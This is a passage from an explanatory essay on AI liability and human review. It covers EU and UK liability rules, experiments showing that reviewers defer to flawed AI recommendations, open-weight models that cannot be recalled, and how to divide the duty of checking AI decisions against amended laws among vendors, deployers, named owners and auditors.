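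People claiming for financial loss or discrimination have to use other laws, which may require them to prove fault, and they often lack the records to do so. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI users and providers easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

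Italy has acted alone with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets anyone harmed by an AI system ask for disclosure of evidence and rely on a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software. Its final report is due in late 2027, and the law has not changed yet, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes.

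### Is a human reviewer enough?

Many organisations assign responsibility by having a person approve each decision. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting bad recommendations and overriding only those. He also argues that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems, because having a reviewer reassures the public.

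Green would instead require the agency to show, before adopting a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that its proposed form of oversight works in tests. The public, or its representatives, would then review that justification. This would at least expose oversight that had never caught an error. But an agency could pass the tests in 2026 and still miss an amendment in 2028, so it would have to repeat them when the law changed.

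In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. The operator then protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A caseworker who signs refusal letters that she has no power to change is in the same position. An investigation could name her as the decision-maker in all 900 wrong refusals.

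Experiments support Green's first criticism fairly strongly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
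| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct answers, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time.

Reviewers in hiring and lending have also followed biased AI recommendations. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair. At the University of Washington, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates with help from an AI system. When its recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time.

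In three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023). The caseworker might therefore be just as likely to approve the wrong refusal if it came from an expert who had not heard about the amendment rather than from the model.

### Reviewers with training, time and authority

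Defenders of human review can reply that most of these experiments test people who have little information or no stake in the result. Their best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help screen calls about possible child abuse. A software fault made the system show them some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff were experienced, could look up other records about the family, and made these decisions every day.

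Training people to use AI does not reliably enable them to catch its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, which Qazi and colleagues published as a preprint, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice and scored 84.9% on average. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73.3%. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training helped somewhat.

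The order in which reviewers work may matter more. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to slow down and think, for example by making their own decision before seeing the computer's. They also liked these arrangements least. An agency could have caseworkers decide a sample of files, say 200 of the 10,000 applications, without first seeing the model's answer.

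All these experiments concern errors of fact or bias under a fixed standard, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers notice that a system is applying an old law. This is probably a different problem, because a reviewer who does not know the new law will think every outdated refusal is correct, however carefully she reads the file. Suppose the agency has 20 caseworkers who each review an equal share of the 150 wrong refusals, and those who have read about the amendment notice half of the wrong refusals they see. If five caseworkers have read about it, they will correct about 19 refusals. If all 20 have, they will correct 75. Adding a second reviewer to each file helps little if both learned the job from the same outdated manual.

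Reviewers who know the law also need time to apply it. If the agency allowed three minutes a file instead of half an hour, it could review all 10,000 applications in 500 hours, but three minutes is hardly enough to find out whether a student supports a child. Spending the full half hour on only the 200 refusals that the amendment affects would take 100 hours. Human review is therefore a poor way to notice a change in the law, and works best once someone has noticed it and found the affected cases.

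European law covers part of this. Article 26 of the AI Act requires reviewers to have training and authority. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it kept a duty to support staff's understanding of AI but added that organisations need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Italy's decree requires qualified staff to review an AI output before the police rely on it in a decision affecting someone, and to document the review. This record can prove that a review took place, but it would show that the reviewer knew the current law only if it also named the provision she applied and its date.

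### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models make it harder to put the responsibility on the provider, because the developer may not know who has copies. If a change in the law makes the model's answers wrong, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot switch off the old copies or make anyone install the new one.

Suppose the grant agency downloads such a model in 2028, trains it further on its own cases and uses it to assess applications. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, so the agency would have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The amended article obliges the original provider to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying, perhaps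 in one sentence of its terms of use, that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The Product Liability Directive has a similar gap because it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the company but not the volunteers who wrote it. Many open-weight models come from large companies, and it is unclear when giving a model away counts as commercial. A court might consider whether the free model brings in customers for paid services.

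Open weights also let the agency save the exact version it used, test it whenever the law changes and repair it without waiting for a vendor. The vendor of a closed model can correct every customer's system at once, but it can also change or withdraw the model without asking them. An agency that lacks the staff to maintain a model gains little from open weights, and should probably include the cost of maintenance when judging whether a free model is affordable.

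### Who should have the job

One position is that the vendor should be responsible, because it understands the model and can correct it for everyone. If 200 agencies use the same software, the vendor can do work that 200 legal departments would otherwise repeat. The main objection is that the new law governs the agencies' decisions, and the vendor may not know how each agency uses the model's scores. The vendor would also have to decide what an ambiguous statute means, and a public agency should not leave that to a private company.

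Another position is that the deployer should review the decisions. The law already binds the deploying agency, which has the files and can stop using the model without anyone's permission. But a small town's housing office may have no one who can test a model, and its contract may prevent it from inspecting how the model works. A deployer also has a reason not to check for errors, since it will have to pay for any it finds. The Australian department decided to pause ten months after its first warning.

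A shared duty seems to fit the facts better, because the knowledge and the power are divided between the two sides. But each side can assume the other is doing the work, as happened in Australia. The usual remedy is to name one person who must make sure all five tasks get done, whoever does them. That person would keep a list of which systems apply which provisions, and ask about each amendment before it takes effect.

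Elish's argument is the best objection to a named owner. If the owner has a title but no budget and no power to stop the system, the organisation has only chosen in advance whom to blame. The owner needs authority to suspend the affected decisions without first persuading the managers who depend on them, and superiors who restart the system against the owner's advice should have to give written reasons.

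Outside auditors are independent of the people who made the mistake. In Australia, outside lawyers noticed the problem. But auditors often find mistakes late. If an agency makes 150 wrong refusals a month and an auditor visits once a year, an amendment the system misses will cause an average of 900 wrong refusals before the next visit, and as many as 1,800 if it takes effect just after a visit. An auditor paid by the agency may also be lenient to keep the client.

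For public benefits and lending, the strongest case is for giving the deployer first responsibility for review, because only the deployer can both stop the decisions and redo them. The deployer should name a person to be responsible for the review, and its contract should require the vendor to report known problems, provide access for testing and deliver a correction by a fixed date. An auditor should compare a few decisions directly with the current statute each year.

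When thousands of deployers apply one shared standard, as American laboratories did with the kidney equation, a professional body or regulator can notice when it changes and publish a date for all of them to switch. It makes little sense for each laboratory to follow the medical debate and decide for itself when to do so. Software companies can supply the new version, but each laboratory still has to install it and check which patients' earlier results it affects.
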